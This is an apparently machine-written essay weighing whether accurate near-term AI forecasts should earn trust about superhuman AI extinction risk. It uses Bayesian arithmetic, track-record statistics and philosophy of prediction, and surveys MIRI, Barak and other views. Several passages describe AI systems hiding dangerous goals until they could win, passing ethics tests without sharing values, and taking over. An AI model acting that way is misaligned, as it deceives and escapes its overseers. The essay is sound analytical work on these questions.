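# Whether being right about near-term AI earns trust about superhuman AI risk

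## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree unusually widely about whether it will one day endanger human survival. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, puts it at effectively zero. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a comparably permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Nobody can check either number yet, because both concern AI systems far more capable than any that exist. People can check claims about what AI will do in the next year or the next five, and some of those who argue about extinction have built a reputation by getting such claims right. The question is how much that reputation should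 count when they make claims about extinction.

In March 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how well they do at it, posed a precise version of this question. Its researchers had spent eight weeks getting people who feared catastrophe from AI (median estimate 20% by 2100) to argue with people who mostly did not (0.12%), and had collected predictions from both sides that will mostly resolve by 2030. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ask whether, and how much, we should believe a side's estimate of the danger by 2100 if it turns out to be mostly right about the AI of 2030. They leave the question open.

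The main difficulty is deciding how much trust a good record should earn. Almost anyone would trust a person with a good record slightly more than a person with a bad one. It is much less clear whether a good record of forecasts about 2030 should move an outsider's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.12% to 0.2%, or to 10%.

### Near-term claims and the superhuman regime

A near-term claim is a claim about AI that people can check within a few years: a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), a date, or whether a technique works on current models. The superhuman regime is the conditions that would hold once AI systems far exceed humans at nearly all tasks, including overpowering humans.

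The superhuman regime requires more than one superhuman skill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, recounts in *The Problem* how Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. This did not cause anyone to lose control of anything. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, whether economic, scientific or military. Researchers often ask about less capable AI. Field asked experts about AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI that beats human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. A forecaster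 could correctly predict the month in which either milestone is reached while the superhuman regime is still some way off.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The word covers both modest and enormous achievements. Developers align a chatbot in a limited sense when they train it to follow instructions and refuse to help with crimes. Aligning a superintelligence would mean robustly directing it at an intended objective. MIRI warns that a model can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values.

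### Rival views of superhuman AI

MIRI holds that catastrophe is the default outcome. Its researchers expect that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence won't be visible in weaker, safer systems, so developers will have to solve them on the first critical try. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

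Others accept that the risk is real but think developers can reduce it by learning from each generation of models. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls them "incrementalists". In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak complains that the book dwells on accidents in reactors and spacecraft and never mentions the ones that succeeded. He also sees nothing in experience with AI so far to suggest a single threshold past which recovery is impossible.

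Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades because firms and institutions have to reorganise before they can benefit from a new technology. They think people can keep control of AI with auditing, monitoring and fail-safes. They also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, and they decline to forecast anything beyond the world of advanced AI they describe.

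Narayanan and Kapoor give no number of their own to compare with MIRI's 90%. They also tell readers of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not count against them, since they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance fast. MIRI's position is similarly hard to test. If the dangerous problems appear only in systems strong enough to kill, good behaviour in current models is weak evidence that the problems are absent. Either position may be correct, and neither is worse for being hard to test, but a near-term record tests them only indirectly. Near-term results matter more to the incrementalists' case, because it depends on lessons from one generation of models applying to the next. Opponents of Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly challenged their premises instead. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six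 of their theses, including slow diffusion and the claim that people can contain the risk through control without alignment.

The camps agree surprisingly well about existing AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the chains of premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Opposing speakers disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree on the state of the technology but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only one podcast and the reasoning that guests voiced, which may differ from the reasoning that persuaded them. Still, if the pattern is general, better information about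 today's models will not settle much by itself, and predictions are the natural place to look for a test.

### Kinds of near-term success

According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extinction depends on three questions that their book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. Correct predictions about near-term AI should count for more when they bear on one of these questions.

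Capability forecasts are predictions about what AI systems will be able to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made a well-known set of them in 2021. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject his picture of the future, call the technical predictions "eerily accurate", though they add that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. A record like this supports a claim about extinction only if the forecasts came from an understanding of AI that also bears on what much stronger systems would pursue, or on what they could do to people who tried to stop them. Many good capability forecasts don't require such an understanding, because someone can correctly extend a trend for five years without having any opinion about what causes it.

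A timeline is a prediction of when AI will reach some milestone. Someone who gets the dates right has shown that they understand the speed of progress, which matters to the risk because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But the date and the outcome are separate claims, and MIRI treats them very differently. Its briefing calls the timing of superintelligence "highly uncertain" and says its staff would not be surprised if it arrived in two years, but would be if it took more than twenty. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares treat loss of control as the one easy prediction about a future whose details are hard to imagine. If they are right that a person can predict the outcome without knowing the date, then a person could also predict dates very well and still be wrong about the outcome.

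Timelines are also harder to score than they seem. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". In the discussion of *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such claims on the forum LessWrong, one evaluator marked this false and said the number of lines was not a relevant measure. Another participant replied that Amodei had probably meant lines of code.

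Success with alignment techniques bears most directly on the dispute. If a researcher predicts that a certain way of training models will stop them from deceiving their users, and it does, that is evidence about how hard alignment is. But it supports a claim about superhuman AI only if the technique works for a reason that still holds once the model could overpower the people who trained it. Yudkowsky and Soares state this requirement in their book's online supplement, which a commenter quotes under Barak's essay. They say developers have to align an AI before it is able to kill them, and the alignment must then "carry over to different conditions". MIRI compares the problem to hiring someone for a position of great power after watching them hold power in a board game, when they knew you were watching. Incrementalists doubt that conditions will change so abruptly. If each model is only somewhat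 more powerful than the last, developers can see whether a technique is starting to fail while the failure is still small.

### Why nobody has a record on superhuman AI

A track record is the scored history of a person's or group's past predictions. Scorers look partly at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy should occur. But calibration alone shows little skill. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone can be perfectly calibrated by saying "30%" every morning, without knowing anything about which days will be wet. Forecasters therefore often use the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Always saying 30% scores 0.21, while saying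 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one scores 0.01.

Superforecasters are generalists who earned that label through high accuracy on short-run questions in earlier forecasting tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, compared them with specialists on threats to humanity and found the specialists more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run. Nobody, including the superforecasters, has a track record on questions like that one.

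Forecasts about superhuman AI can't yet be scored because no AI system has reached that level. MIRI's central claim is also conditional. It says that if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, people will probably die out. If governments ban the technology and no catastrophe occurs this century, the claim will remain untested. Scoring would be difficult even if the technology arrived. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If it doesn't happen by 2100, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance will have assigned that outcome a probability of 0.80, compared with 0.9988 for one who gave it a 0.12% chance. The second probability is only about 1.25 times the first, so even after seventy-odd years the result would only slightly favour the sceptic.

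Forecasters also cannot practise on questions of this kind. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, observes that people improve at forecasting by repeatedly predicting, checking the result and adjusting, and that questions set many years ahead give them few chances to do so. Some shortcuts exist, such as software that lets people forecast past events whose outcome they do not know, but Sempere considers these imperfect for long-range questions in general. They do not help with superhuman AI, because there are no past cases to practise on.

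### Why an outsider looks at records at all

Most people are badly placed to ignore everyone's record and weigh the arguments themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard description of this predicament in *Experts* (2001), which asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other when the novice has no opinions in the field firm enough to judge between them. Goldman considers five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. He suggests that track records may be the best source. A novice who cannot judge claims in the field might seem unable to tell which past claims were right, but Goldman answers that a novice may be able to judge a claim at one time and not at another. In 2000, only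 someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. An expert who keeps getting such things right, especially when there were countless wrong answers to choose from, very likely has information and methods that the novice lacks.

The other four sources give an outsider little help with AI risk. The arguments are long, and experts dispute most of the steps. Credentials don't clearly favor either side. Among the 111 people who answered Field's survey, those least worried about catastrophe knew least about the concepts of AI safety research, but the safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about some parts of ordinary machine learning. The second finding is tentative because only about ten respondents were safety researchers. Counting the experts on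 each side can mislead, because people who worry about AI often share teachers, forums and reading lists, as do people who don't. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert would have followed the first whether the claim was true or false. Both sides also have interests at stake, since companies make money by building AI and safety researchers matter more if the danger is real.

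That leaves track records, which are easier to apply to eclipses than to AI. An astronomer who has correctly predicted the last twenty eclipses deserves trust about the next one because the same mechanics govern all of them. Goldman's inference uses a person's past answers in a domain to judge their new answers in that domain, and much of the dispute between MIRI and its critics is about whether superhuman AI belongs to the same domain as the AI of 2030. Someone could instead hope that good judgement is general and carries over even between unrelated subjects. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) explores this idea with a half-serious investment scheme, which is to find the economists who believed early on, when it was unpopular, that people had reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, and buy whatever shares they recommend. If there is such a thing as reasoning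 ability, something like this should work. However, psychologists who study expertise have found that even within one field, a person can be skilled at some tasks and have little or no skill at others.

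## What a correct prediction can show about a further claim

Probability theory can show how large a change of belief a run of correct forecasts could justify, both if superhuman AI belongs to the same domain as the AI of 2030 and if it does not. It can therefore show how much depends on whether the domain is the same, but it cannot settle that question.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 0.2 therefore has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the new odds once some evidence has come in:

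new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates it with American death figures. About 0.87% of the Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year. Suppose someone picks a person at random from that population and learns that the person was at least 75. Of those who died, 57% were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about ten. The probability that this person died rises from 0.87% to 8.2%. Even with evidence this strong, the person probably survived, because death was so improbable to begin with.

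The same arithmetic applies to an outsider who starts with the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. Moving to 0.2% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, and moving to 10% requires one of about 92. How much a record should count therefore depends on whether its likelihood ratio is closer to 1.7 or 92.

Many correct predictions have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. If people who expect catastrophe and sceptics who don't both gave 90% to AI passing some difficult exam by a certain date, and it passes, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 and the odds of catastrophe don't change. This is true however difficult the exam was and however much the result surprised everyone else. If the sceptics had given 80%, a pass would have had a ratio of 1.125 and raised the odds only slightly, while a failure would have had a ratio of 0.1/0.2 and halved them. So when someone's confident prediction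 is only slightly bolder than a rival's, a failure counts against them more than a success counts in their favour.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor can say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against them. If their view makes rapid gains in capability as probable as MIRI's view does, such gains cannot favour either one. They would also have to accept that stalled progress wouldn't count in their favour.

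A correct prediction can support a further claim in two ways, which have quite different limits. It may confirm a premise that both depend on, or it may raise confidence in the forecaster, whose opinion about the further claim then deserves more weight.

### Confirming a shared premise

Suppose a catastrophe requires both that AI progress is fast (S) and that alignment fails in systems much stronger than today's (T). If S and T are independent and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2.

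If forecasts of fast progress keep coming true until nobody doubts S, the probability of S rises to 1 and the risk doubles to 0.4. Another hundred correct predictions about benchmarks and dates would leave the risk at 0.4, because none of them is evidence about T.

In general, establishing S divides the risk by the earlier probability of S. For someone who was already 90% sure of fast progress, the risk becomes only 1.11 times as high. So when fast progress arrives, people who expected it should hardly change their estimate of the danger, but those who doubted it should raise theirs.

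S and T may not be independent. Fast progress leaves less time for alignment research, so T might have a probability of 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. T still has an overall probability of 0.4, but the risk now starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.6 once S is certain. Both figures are higher than they would be if S and T were independent, but the risk still doubles, and anyone who believes S and T are connected should have started from 0.3.

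The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives an example with the same structure, which he credits to Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. When the boat passes that point and there is no sign, the passengers learn that the waterfall exists but learn nothing about its size, so the risk rises to 10%.

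In a report, Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would be developed by 2070 and a 5% chance of a catastrophe by then. These numbers imply that if he had been certain that such systems would arrive, he would have put the risk at only about 8%. He soon decided that this was too low, because he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He more than doubled the estimate. This corrected his view of how dangerous such systems would be, which he could not have learned from any forecast about whether they would exist.

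The ceiling is easy to miss when someone asserts S and T together. Evidence for S does make "S and T" more probable, so a person who has always asserted both can truthfully say that events have supported their view. But the parts of a view can support each other to different degrees. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described statements whose parts lend each other no credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the example of a statement that the sun is made of helium, that 3 August 2017 falls on a Thursday, and that 17 is a prime number. Confirming the date on a calendar makes the whole statement more probable but gives no evidence about what the sun is made of.

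Evidence can support a theory while counting against one of its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation gives the example of learning that a company's revenue rose. This is some evidence that revenue rose across the industry, since industry-wide growth would explain it. But the company may instead have taken customers from a competitor, so the same fact can make it less probable that the competitor's revenue rose, even though the industry-wide claim entails that it did. Similarly, events could support a forecaster's general picture of AI while making the forecaster's most alarming conclusion less likely. If someone expected AI to advance quickly and to ignore its instructions, rapid progress would show that they were right about the speed, but if that progress came from models that follow instructions well, it would also make the alarming part of their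 forecast less likely.

Philosophers of science have long argued about which parts of a successful theory deserve the credit. Physicists once made good predictions with the caloric theory, which wrongly treated heat as a fluid. Selective realists argue that the parts responsible for the theory's novel successes survived into later physics, and that only those parts had earned belief. But the parts of a theory that help produce correct predictions may also be wrong. Opponents of selective realism cite false assumptions that did help, including some that Adams and Leverrier used to locate Neptune.

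Still, selective realism suggests a practical way to test claims about AI, which is to remove a premise and see whether the forecast still follows. A forecast that only extends a trend doesn't depend on any assumption about what a superintelligence would want, so its success doesn't support such an assumption.

### Raising confidence in the forecaster

A record that shows the forecaster is good at judging claims like T can get past the ceiling. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, illustrates this with a coin. One person watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reports the results, and predicts heads on the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, also with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. The people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the last toss at around one half in the first case and close to 1 in the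 second.

The first 99 tosses of a fair coin have no bearing on the hundredth, so no shared premise connects them. Predicting those 99 correctly supports the forecaster's hundredth prediction only by giving evidence that the forecaster can foresee tosses. A guesser would get all 99 right with a probability of (1/2)⁹⁹, so even someone who thinks it wildly improbable that anybody can foresee coin tosses should conclude that this forecaster has found a way.

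Suppose a reliable forecaster is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an unreliable one on 50%, and that an outsider initially thinks a particular person is equally likely to be either. Each correct prediction multiplies the odds that the person is reliable by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Five correct predictions out of five raise the odds to 1.6⁵, or about 10.5 to 1, which is a probability of 91%. Each wrong prediction multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so four correct predictions and one wrong one give odds of only about 2.6 to 1, or 72%.

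The calculation treats the five questions as independent. If all five were about benchmarks that rise and fall together, a person who guessed the common trend correctly would get all of them right, and the odds would be nearer 1.6 to 1 than 10.5 to 1.

The outsider now has to decide what the forecaster's opinion about superhuman AI is worth. Let *t* be the chance that the forecaster's skill applies to that claim. If it applies, the forecaster is right with probability 0.8, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.5. Averaging the two gives a probability of 0.5 + 0.3*t* of being right and 0.5 − 0.3*t* of being wrong. When this person announces that a catastrophe is coming, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of

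(0.5 + 0.3*t*) / (0.5 − 0.3*t*)

The table shows what this does to two outsiders, one who starts at the sceptics' median of 0.12% and one who starts at 20%.

| Chance that the skill applies (*t*) | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.12% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.48% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.22% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.14% | 22% |

These figures assume that the forecaster is certainly reliable. Five hits leave a 9% chance that the person was guessing, which lowers the three ratios to about 3.4, 1.75 and 1.12. A longer record would raise them again, but only as far as the original figures. If *t* is 0.1, the ratio cannot exceed 1.13, however many more hits of the same kind the forecaster gets.

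Greater accuracy doesn't help much either while *t* is small. If the 80% forecaster were replaced by one who never misses a near-term question, and would never miss on superhuman AI if the skill applied there, the ratio would still be only 1.22 with *t* at 0.1. Raising an outsider's estimate from 0.12% to 10% on this forecaster's word would take a *t* of about 0.98. So the argument is mostly about *t*, which depends on how sharply superhuman AI differs from earlier systems and how widely expert skill applies.

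This problem is easy to miss in Maher's coin example because the hundredth toss is the same sort of event as the other 99. His proof also assumes that a single method produced both the checked and unchecked parts of the hypothesis. That may not be true of predictions about AI. A person may predict dates by extending trend lines and predict extinction by reasoning abstractly about a superintelligence's goals. If so, correct dates are evidence of the person's skill at extending trend lines.

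The formula is also generous in assuming that a forecaster whose skill doesn't apply is equally likely to predict catastrophe or safety, since some people are drawn to one answer by temperament. If a forecaster without relevant skill would have predicted catastrophe 95% of the time whatever the truth, the ratio at a *t* of 0.5 drops from 1.86 to about 1.5. An outsider also has to count the forecasters on the other side. If two people with equally good records and equally relevant skill reach opposite conclusions, their predictions cancel out, since a ratio of 4 multiplied by a ratio of 1/4 is 1.

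### Forecasters who become known because they were right

Starting that calculation at even odds is reasonable if the outsider chose the forecaster before seeing any results. But people usually hear about forecasters because their predictions came true.

If 200 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about six of them will. The chance that at least one does is 99.8%. Finding someone with a perfect record is therefore no evidence that anyone in the crowd has skill.

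Suppose that two of the 200 are skilled enough to be right 80% of the time. Each has about a one-in-three chance of getting all five predictions right, so on average the two produce 0.66 perfect records, while the 198 guessers produce 6.2. A randomly chosen perfect scorer therefore has about a 10% chance of being skilled, compared with 91% in the earlier calculation. Five correct predictions are still equally strong evidence of skill, with a likelihood ratio of 10.5, but the starting odds are now 1 to 99 instead of the even odds assumed earlier.

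Correct predictions can also mislead when the person who made them chooses which ones to show. Someone who guesses on twenty yes-or-no questions will get about ten right and can quote any five of those years later. An outsider who sees only those five learns almost nothing about the guesser's skill, so a record has to include everything the person predicted, preferably on questions that somebody else chose.

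Correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, as Denrell and Fang (2010) show with a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*. They found results consistent with the model in two laboratory experiments and in forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. Forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains. If a reckless economist predicts a crash in 40% of all years, and a careful one foresees one crash in ten and makes no other crash predictions, the reckless economist is four times as likely to have predicted a crash that happens.

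Many people considered fast progress in AI an extreme outcome. Some who predicted it understood the technology, and others may predict upheaval in every field they look at. This correct prediction alone doesn't distinguish the two groups, but checking for upheavals they predicted that never happened might.

### What a person should expect to believe later

Both camps can say what they expect to see by 2030, and those expectations already limit what they can reasonably believe now. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky states the rule: a person's present probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In symbols, for a claim H and a possible observation E,

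P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The equation holds because H is true either with E or with not-E, and the two terms on the right are the probabilities of those cases. In the example with S and T, the outsider is equally likely to learn that S is true, and move to a probability of 0.4, or that S is false, and move to 0. The average is 0.2, where the outsider started. Anyone who expected the evidence to raise their probability on average would already have reason to raise it.

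The rule does allow a person to predict which way their estimate will move. In 2023, Carlsmith imagined someone who gave an 80% chance to GPT-6 being "scary smart", and whose probability of catastrophe was 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. That person's present estimate should be 42%. They will probably become more worried, by eight points, but there is a 20% chance that they will become less worried, by 32 points.

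It follows that nobody should see more than a 1 in *x* chance of their probability ever rising *x*-fold. A sceptic at 0.12% can allow at most a 1.2% chance of ever reaching 10%. If this sceptic thinks there is a one in five chance that the AI of 2030 will be alarming enough to bring them to 10%, their probability today should be at least 2%, not 0.12%. Similarly, someone who is 90% sure of catastrophe can allow at most a 20% chance of ever coming down to 50%, because that would raise their probability of no catastrophe fivefold, from 10% to 50%.

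If one outcome raises the probability of a claim, the opposite outcome has to lower it. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and published an attack on their trials in 1631. In the trials Spee described, a bad life proved the accused woman's guilt, and so did a good life, because witches were said to try to seem virtuous.

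Carlsmith recalls something similar from discussions of AI, where one worried person remarked offhand that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. Deceptive behaviour in today's models can be evidence that superhuman AI will be dangerous only if honest behaviour is evidence that it won't be. Someone who dismisses honest behaviour as evidence, because a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong, must therefore dismiss deceptive behaviour too.

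Bad behaviour can be much stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of catching a model deceiving its users if the model's successors will be dangerous, and a 1% chance if they won't. Catching deception then multiplies the odds of danger by ten, while a clean result multiplies them by about 0.91. Someone may therefore treat bad behaviour as alarming and good behaviour as only slightly reassuring, provided they count every clean result. Seven independent clean results reduce the odds of danger by almost half.

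People don't have to defend their old estimates. Carlsmith's own estimate more than doubled soon after he published it, a change that, by the rule, he should have considered less than 50% likely in advance. He thinks he may have seen enough worrying evidence in the meantime to justify the change, or he may have been wrong at the start, in which case he thinks it is best to say so.

The rule covers only what people expect of their own beliefs. They can still expect other people to change their minds in a particular direction. *Information Validates the Prior*, an economics paper, proves that under certain conditions, two people who start with different probabilities will each expect better information to bring the other's estimate closer to their own starting point. Suppose Anne is 90% sure of catastrophe and Bob 10%, and they agree on a test that comes out positive with probability 0.8 if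 a catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. Anne expects the result to bring Bob, on average, up to 23%, and Bob expects it to bring Anne down to 77%. Both are reasoning correctly. So when members of both camps say that the next few years will bring their opponents round, their confidence only reflects what they already believed.

### Predicting a fact and accommodating it

When a model does something worrying, people who feared superhuman AI can often explain how the behaviour fits their theory. It seems to matter whether they said beforehand that it would happen. Philosophers call a result a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if the theorist already knew it. They have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predictions are stronger evidence for a theory than accommodations.

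William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes thought that prediction had no special virtue. In his view, a person who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that reason is what makes the hypothesis more credible. He thought a lucky guess was no more credible for having been made before the data were seen.

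Arguments for giving special weight to successful predictions often start with the chemist Dmitri Mendeleyev, whose 1871 table had gaps where he said undiscovered elements belonged. Most chemists were sceptical. Then chemists discovered two of the elements, with the properties he had described, and the Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, before Clemens Winkler discovered the third in 1886. Maher points out that the number of known elements that fitted the table had risen from 62 to 64. Two more could hardly have changed so many minds unless it mattered that Mendeleyev had predicted them. Historians disagree about the episode, and Scerri and Worrall dispute that the timing of the predictions played an important part.

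Most of the recent work surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the modest position that prediction matters because it is a sign of something else. Maher thinks it is a sign of a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the coin example to show that prediction isn't always needed. If the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, people trust the subject's next call about equally whether the subject predicted the sequence or merely watched it, because the pattern is visible either way.

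Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober discuss overfitting, which happens when someone adjusts a theory so closely to past data that it captures the noise. They compare Penny, who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, with Annie, who builds hers after seeing all of it. If an outsider can inspect both theories and count their adjustable parts, it no longer matters that Penny made predictions and Annie didn't. If the outsider can't, Penny's success is a reason to think that she didn't overfit. Outsiders to the AI debate usually have trouble telling how many assumptions someone adjusted to make a theory of AI fit the latest model, so a dated prediction protects them against overfitting in a way that a later explanation does not.

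Data can support a claim that was fitted to them. Colin Howson describes an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and uses the share of black ones to estimate the proportion. The data support this estimate very well because there is good reason to trust the model of random draws. Measuring the past speed of AI progress from old benchmark scores can be justified in the same way. It becomes a problem when the measurement is also used as evidence for the model behind it. John Worrall argues that a fact used to set an adjustable part of a theory supports that version of the theory only if there is independent reason to believe the theory's core. For example, a person can choose the year in which AI becomes dangerous to fit the latest trend. The trend then supports that choice of year only for people who already accept that AI will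 become dangerous.

Eric Barnes focuses on the predictor's reasons. He argues that someone who commits to a claim before the evidence is in shows that they have background beliefs that support it, and that success confirms those beliefs. If a forecaster got something right by reasoning from a premise about how training shapes a model's goals, the success may support that premise and, through it, T.

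## Arguments over whether superhuman AI breaks with what came before

A good record on near-term AI gives little reason to trust someone about superhuman AI if the skill behind it stops applying once AI is far more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that conditions will at some point change in a way developers cannot safely test beforehand. Their argument is about alignment techniques, but it also applies to forecasters, because every AI prediction scored so far concerned systems that could not have overpowered humanity.

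### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop its developers from changing its goals, so they can learn from mistakes by testing a model, seeing it misbehave and retraining it. In the second, an AI (or a group of them) would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Developers could not learn from a failure in this period, because it would kill them. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for Time, Yudkowsky contrasts this with other challenges, in which people learned from failure and tried again.

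So developers have to align the AI Before and rely on it staying aligned After. They might hope to avoid this problem by staging the dangerous situation, for example by convincing a weak model that it could seize power and watching what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a test is informative only if developers understand the model's thinking well enough to know that a fake opportunity affects it as a real one would. Developers would have to get that understanding from weak models too. An AI's mind may also change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, especially if AIs design their own successors, so developers would need a sound theory of how such minds change.

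In the last step of their argument, Yudkowsky and Soares say that theories of complicated systems often fail the first time somebody relies on them in fundamentally new conditions. Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but only with a solid understanding of what they are doing, which Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack.

The division into Before and After doesn't by itself make failure likely. One critic pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions matter only if they differ in a way that affects the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares name one such difference, in the AI's incentives. A model that wants power has no reason to rebel until it would win, so a model with dangerous goals and a model without them could behave alike Before and very differently After.

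### Barak's case for continuity

Boaz Barak thinks this picture is too binary. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* he argues that AI's capabilities have grown exponentially but continuously, and that AI passes the human level in different skills at different times, so there will be no single moment when it becomes superhuman. He also argues that people grow more powerful as AI improves, since they can use it to defend themselves and to study how to control it.

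Barak imagines a sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more. Developers then have to generalise only from the problems they have already dealt with to the next one, rather than jump from stopping a chatbot giving out a drug recipe to stopping an AI taking over the world. A tendency to act covertly might grow, shrink or stay the same from one model to the next, but Barak expects it to change gradually enough for people to notice. For it to stay hidden, every model would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still failing at plenty of other tasks. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable turns dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment technique would work one day and fail completely after a run like that.

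Barak rejects the idea that humanity gets only one shot. He thinks it will have many and might miss them all. If AI is heading for catastrophe, he expects the harm it causes to climb exponentially first. But he also says that current alignment methods will not scale, and that people might watch failures grow and still not fix them.

Barak admits that his argument assumes superintelligence will be a scaled-up version of current AI. If it comes from a completely different approach, lessons from current models may not apply, but he says people should then expect it to arrive later. A commenter answered that both routes might work, in which case a new approach could arrive at any time. The possibility of a new approach should also worry anyone who relies on forecasters, since a person who understands today's models very well may understand their replacements no better than anyone else.

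Barak also calls the binary view "anti-empirical". Any success with alignment comes from Before, so it seems no success could change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. Other critics, including Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), have made the related charge that the book's claims are unfalsifiable. This makes the view hard to test, but it could still be true.

### The step that remains

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that the important gap is between situations where people can learn from failures and one where "failure kills the observer". Even if the change is gradual, he argued, methods developed before it must still work after it. A later commenter observed that Barak seems to accept this and to be arguing that developers will be able to manage it. That seems right, and it leaves a narrower dispute. Both sides accept that methods tested on AI that could not defeat humanity will have to work on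 AI that could, but they disagree about how closely the first such AI will resemble earlier ones.

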